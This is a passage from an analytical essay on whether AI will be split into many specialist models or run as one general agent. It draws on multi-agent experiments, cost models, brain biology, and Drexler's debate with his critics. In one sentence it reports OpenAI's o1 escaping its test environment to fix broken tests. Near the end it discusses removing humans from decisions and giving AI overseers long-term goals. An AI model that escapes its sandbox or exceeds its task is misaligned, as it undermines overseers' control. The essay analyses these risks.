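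Kim and colleagues put the overhead at 58% for independent agents, 285% for a team with a coordinator, and 515% for one that also let its members talk to each other. They also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. That threshold may shift, because their formula explained only 37% of the variation in new cases and the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

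Many favourable results for teams come from unfair comparisons. A team makes several attempts at a problem, so researchers should compare it with a single agent that also gets several. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies on this basis. In one of them, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a majority vote over the five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation. Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents given repeated attempts or a matching budget.

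Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents with identical information cannot gain new information by communicating with each other, though the extra reasoning may still help. Separately trained specialists may each have information the others lack, but to benefit from it they must recognise what is relevant, pass it on and interpret it correctly. In an experiment with evidence divided among agents, debate did worse than a control in which the agents received unrelated messages.

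Coordination can still use many extra tokens with newer models. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol on controlling groups of robot arms. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed between 27 and 29 tasks. The teams finished the median task 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. With the largest groups of arms, a hierarchical team took 5.5 hours, compared with 22 for the single agent. The hierarchical team used 1.9 times as many tokens as a more flexible team that created helpers only when it could divide the work.

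The amount of coordination also depends on which agents may communicate with each other. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web programming. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), self-organised groups used about two-thirds of their tokens for coordination. A central coordinator removes the need for most pairs to communicate, but it slowed the work in Wu and colleagues' tests.

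These experiments mostly measure the drawbacks of separation and provide little evidence about its benefits, since the agents in a team usually ran on the same model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that teams are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for instance in their permissions, models, owners or expertise. A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent may have to be separate regardless of the drawbacks. But splitting a general model into ten specialists with the same owner is worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh the coordination overhead.

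### When a lesson should go into a shared model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs 1 unit to teach a lesson to a specialist and 10 units to teach it safely to a general model, including replay and testing. Teaching the general model is then cheaper when more than ten specialists would need the lesson, and teaching the specialists separately is cheaper when fewer than ten would.

The ratio of 10 is not a measurement. In the earlier worked example, the general model's update cost about six times as much as the specialist's. That ratio would lower the break-even point to about six specialists, while heavy replay or a much larger test would raise it.

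Now suppose there are a hundred specialists and every lesson concerns either one of them or all of them. If a fraction *q* of lessons concerns them all, the average cost per lesson is:

separate specialists = 100*q* + (1 − *q*)

general model = 10

The two are equal when *q* is 1/11, so the general model does better if more than about 9% of lessons are useful to everyone. A third design does better than both in this simple case. A shared base learns the general lessons at a cost of 10 each, and a hundred modules built on it learn the local ones at a cost of 1 each.

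| Share of lessons that everyone needs | Separate specialists | General model | Shared base with modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 10 | 5.5 |

The advantage of the shared base depends on the modules still working after the base changes. If the developer had to retrain all hundred modules, at a cost of 1 each, after every general lesson, that lesson would cost 110 instead of 10. With 10% general lessons, the average would rise to 11.9, worse than either alternative. The developer should therefore update the modules often but save up general lessons for occasional changes to the base. If each change includes 50 general lessons, retraining the modules adds only 2 to the cost of each, and the average falls to 2.1.

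Serving and coordination costs can outweigh all these differences because they recur with every request. In the worked example, updating a specialist instead of the general model saves $7,000. Suppose that dividing the work among specialists adds 500 tokens of messages to each request, at $2 per million tokens. The extra messages cost a tenth of a cent per request, so they cancel the saving after 7 million requests. A product with 100 million users who each send one request a day would reach that number in less than two hours. Sending a request directly to a single specialist avoids most of this cost, but works only when that specialist can do the whole job.

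Premise 5 therefore holds when lessons are local and work rarely crosses between fields, but it fails when many specialists need the same lessons or have to keep consulting each other.

### What firms buy and sell in late 2026

Companies' choices are a rough check on this model. Many choose something between renting the best general model and training small models from scratch. They would rent the general model if most lessons were general, and train from scratch if most were local and the general ones hardly mattered.

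*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, an information company, continues training a strong open model on its own data and then puts it through several further stages. Cursor, Reddit, Cisco and others are trying variations of this approach. These companies usually tried something cheaper first. At Thomson Reuters, simple adapters improved performance on the tasks they targeted but damaged other abilities. C3 AI, a business software company, organises data in its own way, which does not appear in public training material. General models passed 11% of the company's coding tests when they could only look up the documentation. Agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each answer took about two minutes.

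These cases are consistent with using a shared base model with local changes, but they also show that adapters are not always enough. A company that changes all the weights needs enough traffic to fill its own batches. Thomson Reuters can spread the cost of one modified model over many customers, which a small law firm could not do.

Liang and colleagues report that developers of leading models, including DeepSeek and Nvidia, increasingly train specialists from one starting model and then combine them into a single model. This lets them benefit from focused training without having to serve a separate model for each skill.

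Replacing the base is expensive in practice, as the break-even model would suggest. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside a working product. Of those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month, while only 13% found the change almost effortless. Adapting the surrounding software therefore accounts for much of the expense of a new base, and calculations of training compute leave it out.

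Competition, as well as cost, can be a reason to keep a separate model. PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026) reports that the banks Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan have built proprietary systems, and argues that a company gains no edge from renting the same general model as its competitors. A bank with that motive might refuse to pool its lessons even if pooling were free.

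## Biological evidence on size, learning cost and modularity

Some supporters of modular AI appeal to evolution, which has been producing learning systems for hundreds of millions of years, whereas firms have been choosing between general and specialised models for only a few. Goldfeder and colleagues compare specialised AI to organisms adapted to a niche, and O'Neill and Partridge believe that brains freeze the signals between their parts after childhood. The argument is that connections and learning both use energy, so a large brain with every part connected to every other would use too much. On this view, natural selection favours brains with specialised regions and colonies with specialised workers. If similar limits apply to AI, its developers should end up with specialised models.

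### What a ten times larger cortex would need

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) combined measurements of glucose use with counts of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. A human brain has 1,213 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and uses 1,264 times as much glucose. Across the six species, glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 and did not rise with brain size. On this account, the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy because it has so many neurons.

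Energy use rises more slowly with brain volume. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that energy use grows as the 0.86 power of volume, so a brain ten times as large uses about seven times as much energy. Herculano-Houzel attributes the difference to the lower density of neurons in larger brains.

Wiring grows faster than either. Grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and local connections, while white matter contains the long fibres between distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, found that white matter grows as about the 1.23 power of grey matter. They explain this with geometry. If every patch of cortex sends out the same amount of long fibre, then:

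white matter volume ∝ surface of the cortex × typical fibre length

The surface area of the cortex is its grey matter volume, *G*, divided by its thickness, and the thickness grows as about *G*^0.1. Fibres have to cross a larger brain, so their length grows as the cube root of the volume, or *G*^0.33. Multiplying surface area by fibre length gives the exponent, 1 − 0.1 + 0.33 = 1.23.

Each neuron in a larger cortex also connects to a smaller percentage of the others. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, calculates that this percentage is inversely proportional to the cube root of grey matter volume, although a signal can still cross the network in about two steps. The table shows the results of applying these rules to a human cortex with ten times as many neurons, assuming grey matter volume grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

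| | Human cortex today | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 16 billion | 160 billion |
| Energy per day | 249 kilocalories | 2,490 kilocalories |
| Grey matter volume, relative to today | 1 | 10 |
| White matter volume, relative to today | 1 | 17 |
| Percentage of other neurons each one connects to, relative to today | 1 | 0.46 |

By Herculano-Houzel's figures, a human body uses about 2,600 kilocalories a day, so the enlarged cortex would need almost all of that energy. Even much smaller brains can be hard to feed. An orangutan's brain needs only about 180 kilocalories a day, yet orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce, despite eating for four to five hours a day.

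The figure for white matter is less certain. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, got an exponent of 1.28 from 45 species of mammals, which would mean 19 times as much white matter for ten times as much grey matter. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* (2010) got 1.18 for monkeys and apes, which would mean 15 times as much. Mota and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, reject a single rule for all mammals, and therefore also the claim that evolution has minimised wiring everywhere. Rodents and primates certainly differ. According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, a cortex with ten times as many neurons has about 9 times the volume in primates but 45 times in rodents.

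Large brains also use some of their extra volume to save energy. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* reports that, from shrews to whales, white matter shifts from thin fibres towards thick, insulated ones, which take up more room but carry signals faster and use less energy.

These results give a reason for sparse wiring within a brain. If every neuron connected to every other, ten times as many neurons would need a hundred times as many connections. But we can infer little about learning from these results, because most of the brain's energy keeps its neurons running. Herculano-Houzel notes that visual stimulation raises energy production in the human visual cortex by only 8% to 12%. The closest equivalent in AI to the brain's energy use is the cost of serving a model, not of updating it.

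### What a lasting memory costs an insect

Experiments on fruit flies measure the cost of learning more directly. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) trained flies to associate an odour with a shock. Flies that rest between rounds of training form a long-term memory, which requires new proteins. Flies that train without rests form a less stable memory that does not. They then took away all food and water. Flies with the long-term memory died on average four hours, or 19%, earlier than the control flies, according to a news report by Fagan (2005). Flies with the less stable memory survived as long as the controls.

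Hungry flies avoid this burden by not forming long-term memories. Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, starved flies for about 21 hours before the same kind of training. They gave some starved and some well-fed flies a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The drug weakened memory only in the well-fed flies, which showed that the starved flies had formed only the less demanding kind of memory, which doesn't need protein synthesis. The researchers then used heat to activate a few dopamine-releasing neurons during the rests between training sessions. This made starved flies form long-term memories again, but they survived for about 30% less time. Activating the same neurons without training did not shorten survival.

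Starved flies still form a long-term memory of an odour paired with sugar, even after a single round of training. Plaçais and Preat suggest that the food a fly finds using this memory provides far more energy than the memory uses. Learning can therefore be worthwhile even when it takes a lot of energy.

Other animals show similar trade-offs. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* (2020) lists slower development in mites and fewer offspring in guppies and butterflies. The evidence from honeybees is mixed. In *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees* (2026), Watrobska, Codd and colleagues found that trained bees drank significantly more sugar solution over the next 20 hours than bees given the same rewards without an odour. But they found no difference in the carbon dioxide that groups of five bees produced,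 measured at four times up to 72 hours after training. The extra energy use may be too small for this method to detect.

None of these experiments varied how much the animal already knew. They support the biological equivalent of premise 1, that learning takes energy, but do not test premise 2, that learning takes more energy when there is more knowledge to protect.

### Why a crowded network wastes energy

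Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, used a simulation to study how the cost rises as a network stores more. A single artificial neuron had to sort random patterns into two groups. They assumed that changing a synapse, the connection between two neurons, uses energy in proportion to the size of the change. Learning one pattern often partly undoes the changes made for another, so the synapses wander towards a solution instead of moving straight to it. For *P* patterns and *N* synapses, the wandering path uses more energy than the direct one by a factor of about:

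√(π*P*) / (2 − *P*/*N*)

The neuron can store at most about 2*N* patterns. With 1,000 synapses, the formula gives a factor of 56 for 1,000 patterns and 770 for 1,900. Li and van Rossum put the actual factor for 1,900 patterns at about 900.

At first sight this confirms premise 2, because learning becomes much more expensive as the network stores more. But the cause is crowding, and a larger network relieves it. Li and van Rossum's formula for the number of updates makes it possible to compare neurons of different sizes that all learn 1,900 patterns:

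| Synapses | Total change, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 380 million |
| 2,850 | 6.1 million |
| 10,000 | 12 million |

A neuron nearly three times as large uses about a sixtieth of the energy. Energy use rises again in a much larger neuron because every update changes more synapses. Li and van Rossum found a similar best size for a network that recognises handwritten digits. These findings, like those of Marek and colleagues, suggest that a nearly full specialist can be harder to update than a general model with spare capacity.

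Li and van Rossum also propose a way for brains to save energy, called synaptic caching. Each synapse collects changes in a temporary form that takes little energy, and makes them permanent only after they pass a threshold, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out first. In a more realistic simulation of neurons, this saved 80% of the energy, assuming that temporary changes never faded and took no energy to maintain. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* (2024) compares the method to training programs that combine the changes from many examples before adjusting a model's weights. The same reasoning supports collecting lessons as notes and training on them later, as Dorovatas and colleagues propose.

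### Networks that became modular when connections cost something

In biology, a network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether penalising connections is enough to make networks modular. They simulated the evolution of small networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right. The best networks in each generation produced the most offspring, which had random mutations. In half of the experiments, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections.

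Modularity here is the share of connections that fall within clusters, minus the share expected by chance. After 25,000 generations, it reached 0.42 in networks evolved with a connection cost and 0.18 in those evolved without one. The networks put the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one. The networks evolved with a cost also gave correct answers slightly more often.

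The modular networks also adapted faster when the question changed. After Clune and colleagues changed it to whether there was an object on either side, the networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to answer perfectly, while the others needed 65. With the questions in the opposite order, the networks with a connection cost needed 12 generations and the others about 220.

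However, both questions divide neatly into a left half and a right half. When the task needed information from all the pixels, a connection cost still made the networks more modular, but less so than on the divisible task. Much of an AI system's work may be harder to divide. For example, advice on moving a factory abroad may involve tax, employment law and engineering at once. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) found that connection costs can also produce modules within larger modules, a structure that may suit such work better than a flat set of specialists.

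*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) applied the same method to forgetting. Simulated animals had to learn which of four summer foods were poisonous, then which of four winter foods were, and the seasons alternated for three years. An animal that ate everything scored 0.5, and one that made no mistakes scored 1. Animals whose networks had evolved with a connection cost scored 0.94, and those whose networks had evolved without one scored 0.78. When the experiment was repeated with the animals' learning erased at the end of every season, both groups scored 0.91, so the advantage came from remembering earlier seasons.

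The networks with a connection cost also had fewer than half as many connections, and Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that this sparsity reduced forgetting by itself. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* (2017) points out that the networks did not develop one module for summer and another for winter. Instead, 31% of the runs with a connection cost and 4% of those without one produced a separate module that handled reward and punishment and controlled learning elsewhere in the network. Removing the neurons that turn learning up or down lowered the scores to 0.72 with a connection cost and 0.70 without one.

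Modular structure therefore helps little unless something also controls where learning happens. Sparse expert models have the same problem when a router sends unrelated material to one expert. The networks in these experiments were tiny, with ten inputs and at most 150 connections, and each was the brain of one animal. The experiments are better evidence for limiting which parts of a model an update changes than for splitting the model up.

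### Fast learning, slow learning and critical periods

Real brains also separate fast and slow learning. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out the theory of complementary learning systems. In this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, quickly stores individual experiences, while the cortex gradually learns what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences so the cortex can learn from them a little at a time, mixed with older ones. The theory helps explain why people with a damaged hippocampus struggle to form new memories of events but keep much of what they learned long before.

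A simple rule shows why one speed is not enough:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (latest experience − old estimate)

A learner with a learning rate of 100% remembers the latest experience exactly but loses the average of earlier ones. At a rate of 1%, one unusual day barely changes the estimate, but if the experience matters, reactivating it 100 times closes 63% of the gap between the estimate and that experience.

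The theory supports replay and designs such as Nested Learning, in which some layers change faster than others. But it doesn't support dividing AI by subject, because the hippocampus stores experiences of work, friends and places, and the cortex learns from all of them. A developer who copied this arrangement would build a general model with a fast memory, not separate models for tax and chemistry.

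Brains also restrict some kinds of learning to a critical period early in life, when experience can reshape part of the brain much more easily than it can later. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that keeping one of a kitten's eyes closed during its first three months made most neurons in the visual cortex stop responding to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had little effect. Adults do keep some ability to change, though. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved a mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons in the visual cortex of adult rats, and closing one eye then changed the neurons' responses again.

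Critical periods fit the idea of a frozen interface, since many other parts of the brain rely on signals from the visual cortex. But stability may have other benefits, such as saving energy once vision works well. Adults also keep learning with a stable visual system, as when a medical student learns to read X-rays. The nearest equivalent in AI is a frozen general model with trainable parts built on it.

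### Specialised workers in insect colonies

An insect colony is more like a set of modular services, because each worker has its own brain and learns separately. In many species, workers in larger colonies are more specialised. Yuko Ulrich and colleagues found in 2018 that clonal raider ants divided their work more clearly as their groups grew, even when the groups were small and the workers were genetically almost identical.

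Learning costs are not needed to explain why ants specialise. A small difference in sensitivity can give two ants different roles, even if both could do either job equally well. If one starts feeding larvae when their hunger signal reaches 3 and the other starts at 5, the first usually feeds them before the signal reaches 5, so the second rarely does and has time for other jobs.

Specialists are not always better at their jobs, either. In 2008, Anna Dornhaus found no evidence that more specialised workers were more efficient in the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*. In later work on the same species, workers in larger colonies were no more specialised than those in smaller ones. A colony can benefit from dividing its work, but that division is weak evidence that specialisation makes learning easier.

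### Which inferences carry over to AI

The biological results give developers good reason to limit which parts of a network an update changes, to store lessons in a form that uses few resources before making them permanent, and to connect distant parts sparsely. Developers can do all of this within one general model. The results would suggest that AI will consist of many separate models only if AI shared animals' limits, and several of those limits don't apply to it.

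The most important difference between animals and AI is that a developer can update one model and copy the result. If a hundred flies need to avoid the same smell, each has to use energy to form its own memory. Honeybees can tell one another the direction and distance of flowers by dancing, but a bee cannot pass on its synapses, so each new forager has to learn for itself how to get at the nectar. By contrast, a trillion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. AI therefore has less need than animals to divide up learning.

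The comparison with animals is closest when firms keep what their AI systems learn confidential. If a hundred firms each teach the same skill to a private copy of a model, they pay for that training a hundred times between them, because each copy has to learn separately, much as each fly does.

Energy also constrains brains far more than AI models. The 2,490 kilocalories that would use up almost all of a person's daily food equal 2.9 kilowatt-hours, which cost 23 cents at the electricity price assumed earlier. Larger brains could evolve only if animals found enough extra food to support them, whereas a developer can enlarge a model whenever customers will pay for the improvement.

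Chips have wiring costs too. Li and van Rossum point out that moving data between kinds of memory uses considerable power in modern computers, whereas a synapse can hold temporary and permanent changes in the same place. Clune and colleagues mention that another research group also got modular designs when it added a connection cost to the simulated evolution of computer chips. So it is reasonable to expect AI hardware to keep most communication local.

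But keeping communication local does not require a separate model for each subject. Developers already split single large models across many accelerators. They can also move weights to other machines when demand changes, while a brain has to keep most of the long-distance wiring it grew.

A system's modularity does not determine how many agents it contains. The visual cortex and the hippocampus have different functions, but they belong to one animal and cannot move to another. Ants in a colony have separate bodies, but their interests largely coincide because most workers help relatives reproduce instead of having their own offspring. Conflicts still occur in insect colonies. For example, honeybee workers sometimes lay their own eggs, and other workers eat them.

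AI services could be as closely integrated as the parts of a brain, or they could belong to rival companies with conflicting aims. The same modular structure can exist within one agent or across many, so biology does not support premise 6.

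## Whether specialised services would remain separate from a general agent

Premise 6 assumes that separate models would also be separate agents, meaning systems that each choose actions to pursue a goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Eric Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most detailed case for expecting AI to stay divided.

### Drexler's model of AI services

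Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a common picture of advanced AI, in which one system improves itself, overtakes people at nearly everything and acts on the world to achieve its own goals. Each service performs a bounded task, delivering a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. His main example is translation. A system may need to know law, history and chemistry to translate a page well, but its task ends when the page is translated, and collecting money or resisting replacement would only waste its resources.

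The services become general as a group because some of them develop new services. When a client wants something that no existing service can do, one system interprets the request and another suggests designs. Others build the new service, test it, and monitor it in use. AI could therefore greatly speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but each would have a limited task.

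Drexler also disputes that a group of capable agents amounts to one big agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent with consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising a single score, called utility. But there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents. Suppose agent A gives plan X a utility of 1 and plan Y a utility of 0, while agent B gives them 0 and 0.6. X has the higher total. Multiplying B's utilities by ten changes none of B's choices, but it gives Y the higher total.

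A client can also benefit from disagreement between services, for example by asking one to propose a plan and a rival to criticise it. Drexler thinks some groups of services might not stay divided. People could combine services into an agent that maximises money, and connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He says the second possibility needs more study.

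### Where his reasons meet the argument about learning costs

Most of Drexler's reasons concern usefulness and control. He thinks bounded services are easier to test, and that a general agent would offer little that a collection of services could not. Both claims could be true even if updating a general model cost nothing, but O'Neill and Partridge's argument depends on such updates being expensive.

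Drexler comes closest to the cost argument when he discusses how people learn. Different people can study organic chemistry and financial management at the same time because neither subject depends much on the other. He expects AI to learn loosely connected subjects through loosely connected processes. However, one of his examples is a sparse expert model for translation, which divided the work among experts inside a single model.

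Drexler's account of pooled experience favours fewer models. If *N* cars send their driving records to one developer, the fleet gathers experience *N* times as fast as a single car, and each car's share of the training cost falls to 1/*N*. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, together they cover 3 million miles daily, which would take one car 274 years. Drexler applies this reasoning to agents with similar tasks. As models get better at applying what they learn in one field to another, more tasks count as similar.

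The services model also keeps learning separate from work, much as Cursor does when it tests each new version of its model before release. An agent that changes its own weights during a job would not fit this description. Its abilities could change between tests, and its tasks would be less clearly bounded because it would carry experience from one job into the next. If learning on the job stays expensive, AI will be easier to keep in the form Drexler describes, whether the models are general or specialised.

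### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool shows that action to its user, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route for the user to follow, whereas a self-driving car is an agent because it drives the route itself.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly because waiting for human approval slows tools down. If approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast, so a trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed. The person may also make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of people and programs, the people at first chose most of the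 moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

The other reason is that agents can learn better by choosing their own data, computation and actions. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 patients and wants to find the best of ten drugs. A fixed plan gives each drug to 100 patients. A system that can act on early results might try each drug on 20 patients, drop the seven worst, and divide the other 800 among the remaining three. Each of those three would then have about 287 patients instead of 100. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when action doesn't help.

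These arguments are strong against the view that AI will only answer questions, but much weaker against Drexler's model, which allows for agents. The system that runs the drug trial chooses its own data, but it can stop when the trial ends. Language models also gained much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing any actions. Agency can therefore be very useful for part of a system's work without the whole system needing an open-ended goal.

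Developers have since moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI laboratories are trying to build agents because customers want them, and argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a problem for the idea of a bounded service, because a system with a limited task can still use means that nobody expected.

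### Whether bounded services could compete

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees that services will probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before any single system can do all of it. But he argues that later, powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

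Some work is hard to divide among separate services. While writing his critique, Ngo kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revised it. He cannot see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. An AI system might still have modules, but he expects systems that learn their own internal structure to outperform those whose structure people must design and understand. He also points out that if a module could count as a service without its task being known in advance, so could each lobe of the human brain.

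Many jobs also need the same abilities. A lawyer and an engineer both have to read, plan and judge what other people want. Ngo thinks that if a hundred services need these abilities, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them and can quickly pick up new tasks. Drexler would instead make each shared ability a separate service. For example, a driving system may rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but it could consult a model of human behaviour that has learned about children from playgrounds.

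A shared base model with adapters is a compromise between these positions. Developers build the common abilities once, as Ngo recommends, and update the adapters separately. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, dividing the work among agents helped with some tasks and hurt with others, so the results do not settle the question.

Ngo's other concern is that companies will gradually remove people from decisions. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategy, the company has no reason to keep one. It might then join its narrow systems into one that makes decisions itself, with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. But Drexler argues in his report that companies have little incentive to do it. He reasons that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that a system that can make excellent decisions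 can also suggest excellent options to a person.

Gwern's formula partly supports Drexler. If a board takes a day to approve a plan that takes a year to carry out, removing the board saves less than 0.3% of the time. But the saving grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If the plan takes only a week to carry out, removing the board saves an eighth of the time.

### How large the natural units are

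The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, sees this as a disagreement about "lumpiness". A lump is a set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if they were divided among several services. Drexler expects mostly small lumps, while his critics expect at least one big enough to be dangerous.

Hanson compares this with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. As Coase argued, firms tend to do better by keeping work internal only when it needs close coordination or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Hanson says most scholars therefore no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. He accuses the critics of ignoring this history and treating future AI as having hardly any internal structure.

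Training costs suggest that general ability comes as one large lump and specialised abilities as many small ones. In the earlier estimates for FlexOlmo, the public base model accounted for about three-quarters of the cost of training it and its seven specialists. Hanson's reasoning implies that most firms should get the base model from a few suppliers and develop the local parts themselves, which is roughly what companies such as Thomson Reuters do. General ability can thus be very lumpy even when the tasks are not. But a base model is not yet an agent, because it pursues no goal until someone gives it a task.

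Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, expected AI services to come in larger lumps over time. He thought structured collections of services would come first because they need less computing power. Once someone could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform them at most tasks. Hanson replies that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that larger ones will need more. That may be true, but a system with a lot of internal structure can still be a single agent.

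### How the forecast has held up

Drexler imagined specialised systems that provide specialised services. Large language models turned out to be much more general, so a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In a 2023 review of his own report, Drexler accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build, though he did not think it settled the matter.

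He revised the picture in his June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*. The essay describes general models that direct specialised agents, so that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role." In this account, knowledge has a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised fields. This resembles a shared base with modules, and is closer to what developers have built than a set of unrelated specialists.

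In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that events have supported his approach, because systems with several components have become dominant and "agentic" software mostly organises bounded tasks. His forecast has done well on bounded roles but badly on separately built models. Developers divide work among many roles, but they often use one general model for several of them, with different instructions. Liang and colleagues report that some developers also train specialist models and then combine them into one.

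It is too early to judge Drexler's claim that open-ended agents offer little of value. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, written by a long-time admirer, describes the rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. Animals evolved to survive, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks, so Drexler sees no reason to assume that intelligent systems must want to preserve themselves. But language models learn from human writing and can easily play an ambitious character, which Drexler called "far from reassuring" in 2023.

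### Leaders, principals and providers

Bradley, who proposed merging users' agents overnight, classifies groups of agents by how many leaders, principals and providers they have. Leaders are the agents or processes that make high-level decisions, principals are the people or organisations that give instructions, and providers are the companies that supply the models. Claude Tag, an agent that a whole team can use in the workplace chat program Slack, has several principals but one provider.

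In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about 1,200 agents worked together through a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages. Nobody had appointed a leader for the whole group. Agents became influential by finding and sharing information or, in one case, by being the first to propose the idea. Bradley counts this less familiar arrangement as having many leaders and one provider, and arguably one principal, since all the work came from a single evaluation.

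A group with many leaders may still act as a single agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, has suggested treating a group of superintelligent systems as one agent if they negotiate to avoid the greater losses of conflict. Bradley objects that this would include much of international relations, where countries negotiate but clearly remain separate. A stricter test is whether the members work towards the same result and would change their own plans to achieve it. Bradley's three numbers are useful for this test but don't measure how long the goal lasts, which matters most for Drexler's bounded services.

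### A general model that directs a hundred specialists

Suppose a hundred firms each train and update one specialist, and a general model divides work among them. The general model might be no more than a dispatcher. Drexler describes a way to do this by giving every request and every service a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The dispatcher then sends each request to the service with the most similar list, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

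similarity = (request · service) / (length of request × length of service)

If a request has the list (3, 4), a tax service has (4, 3) and a translation service has (4, −3), the request's similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, to the tax service and 0 to the translation service. The dispatcher sends the request to the tax service and does nothing else, so the specialists stay as separate as they were before.

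Suppose the general model has a budget, a record of every specialist's past work, and instructions to maximise one company's profit over five years. It decides which specialists to use, what to tell them and when to stop using them. Ngo has this kind of overseer in mind when he argues that combining modules for unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world, and that directing complex plans requires training over very long periods. Even if every specialist were narrow and forgot each job when it ended, the system as a whole would still pursue a long-term goal.

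Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes such an arrangement, in which several models propose competing plans and people choose between them with advice from other models. Specialists then carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets, while monitors look for problems. The people, rather than any single model, hold the five-year goal and can revise it. Whether companies would accept the resulting delay is the same question of competitiveness that divides Ngo and Drexler.

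Updating the specialists takes the same effort whether they work under a dispatcher, an overseer or a human board. But an overseer brings back some of the effort that specialisation was supposed to avoid. It needs current information about what each specialist can do and enough knowledge of each field to detect bad work, so someone has to keep a broad model up to date as well.

Outside ownership of the specialists limits the overseer more than their separate training does. If other companies own the specialists, the overseer cannot retrain them, and their owners can refuse a job. A company that owns all the models faces neither limit.

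### Specialists with a shared memory and objective

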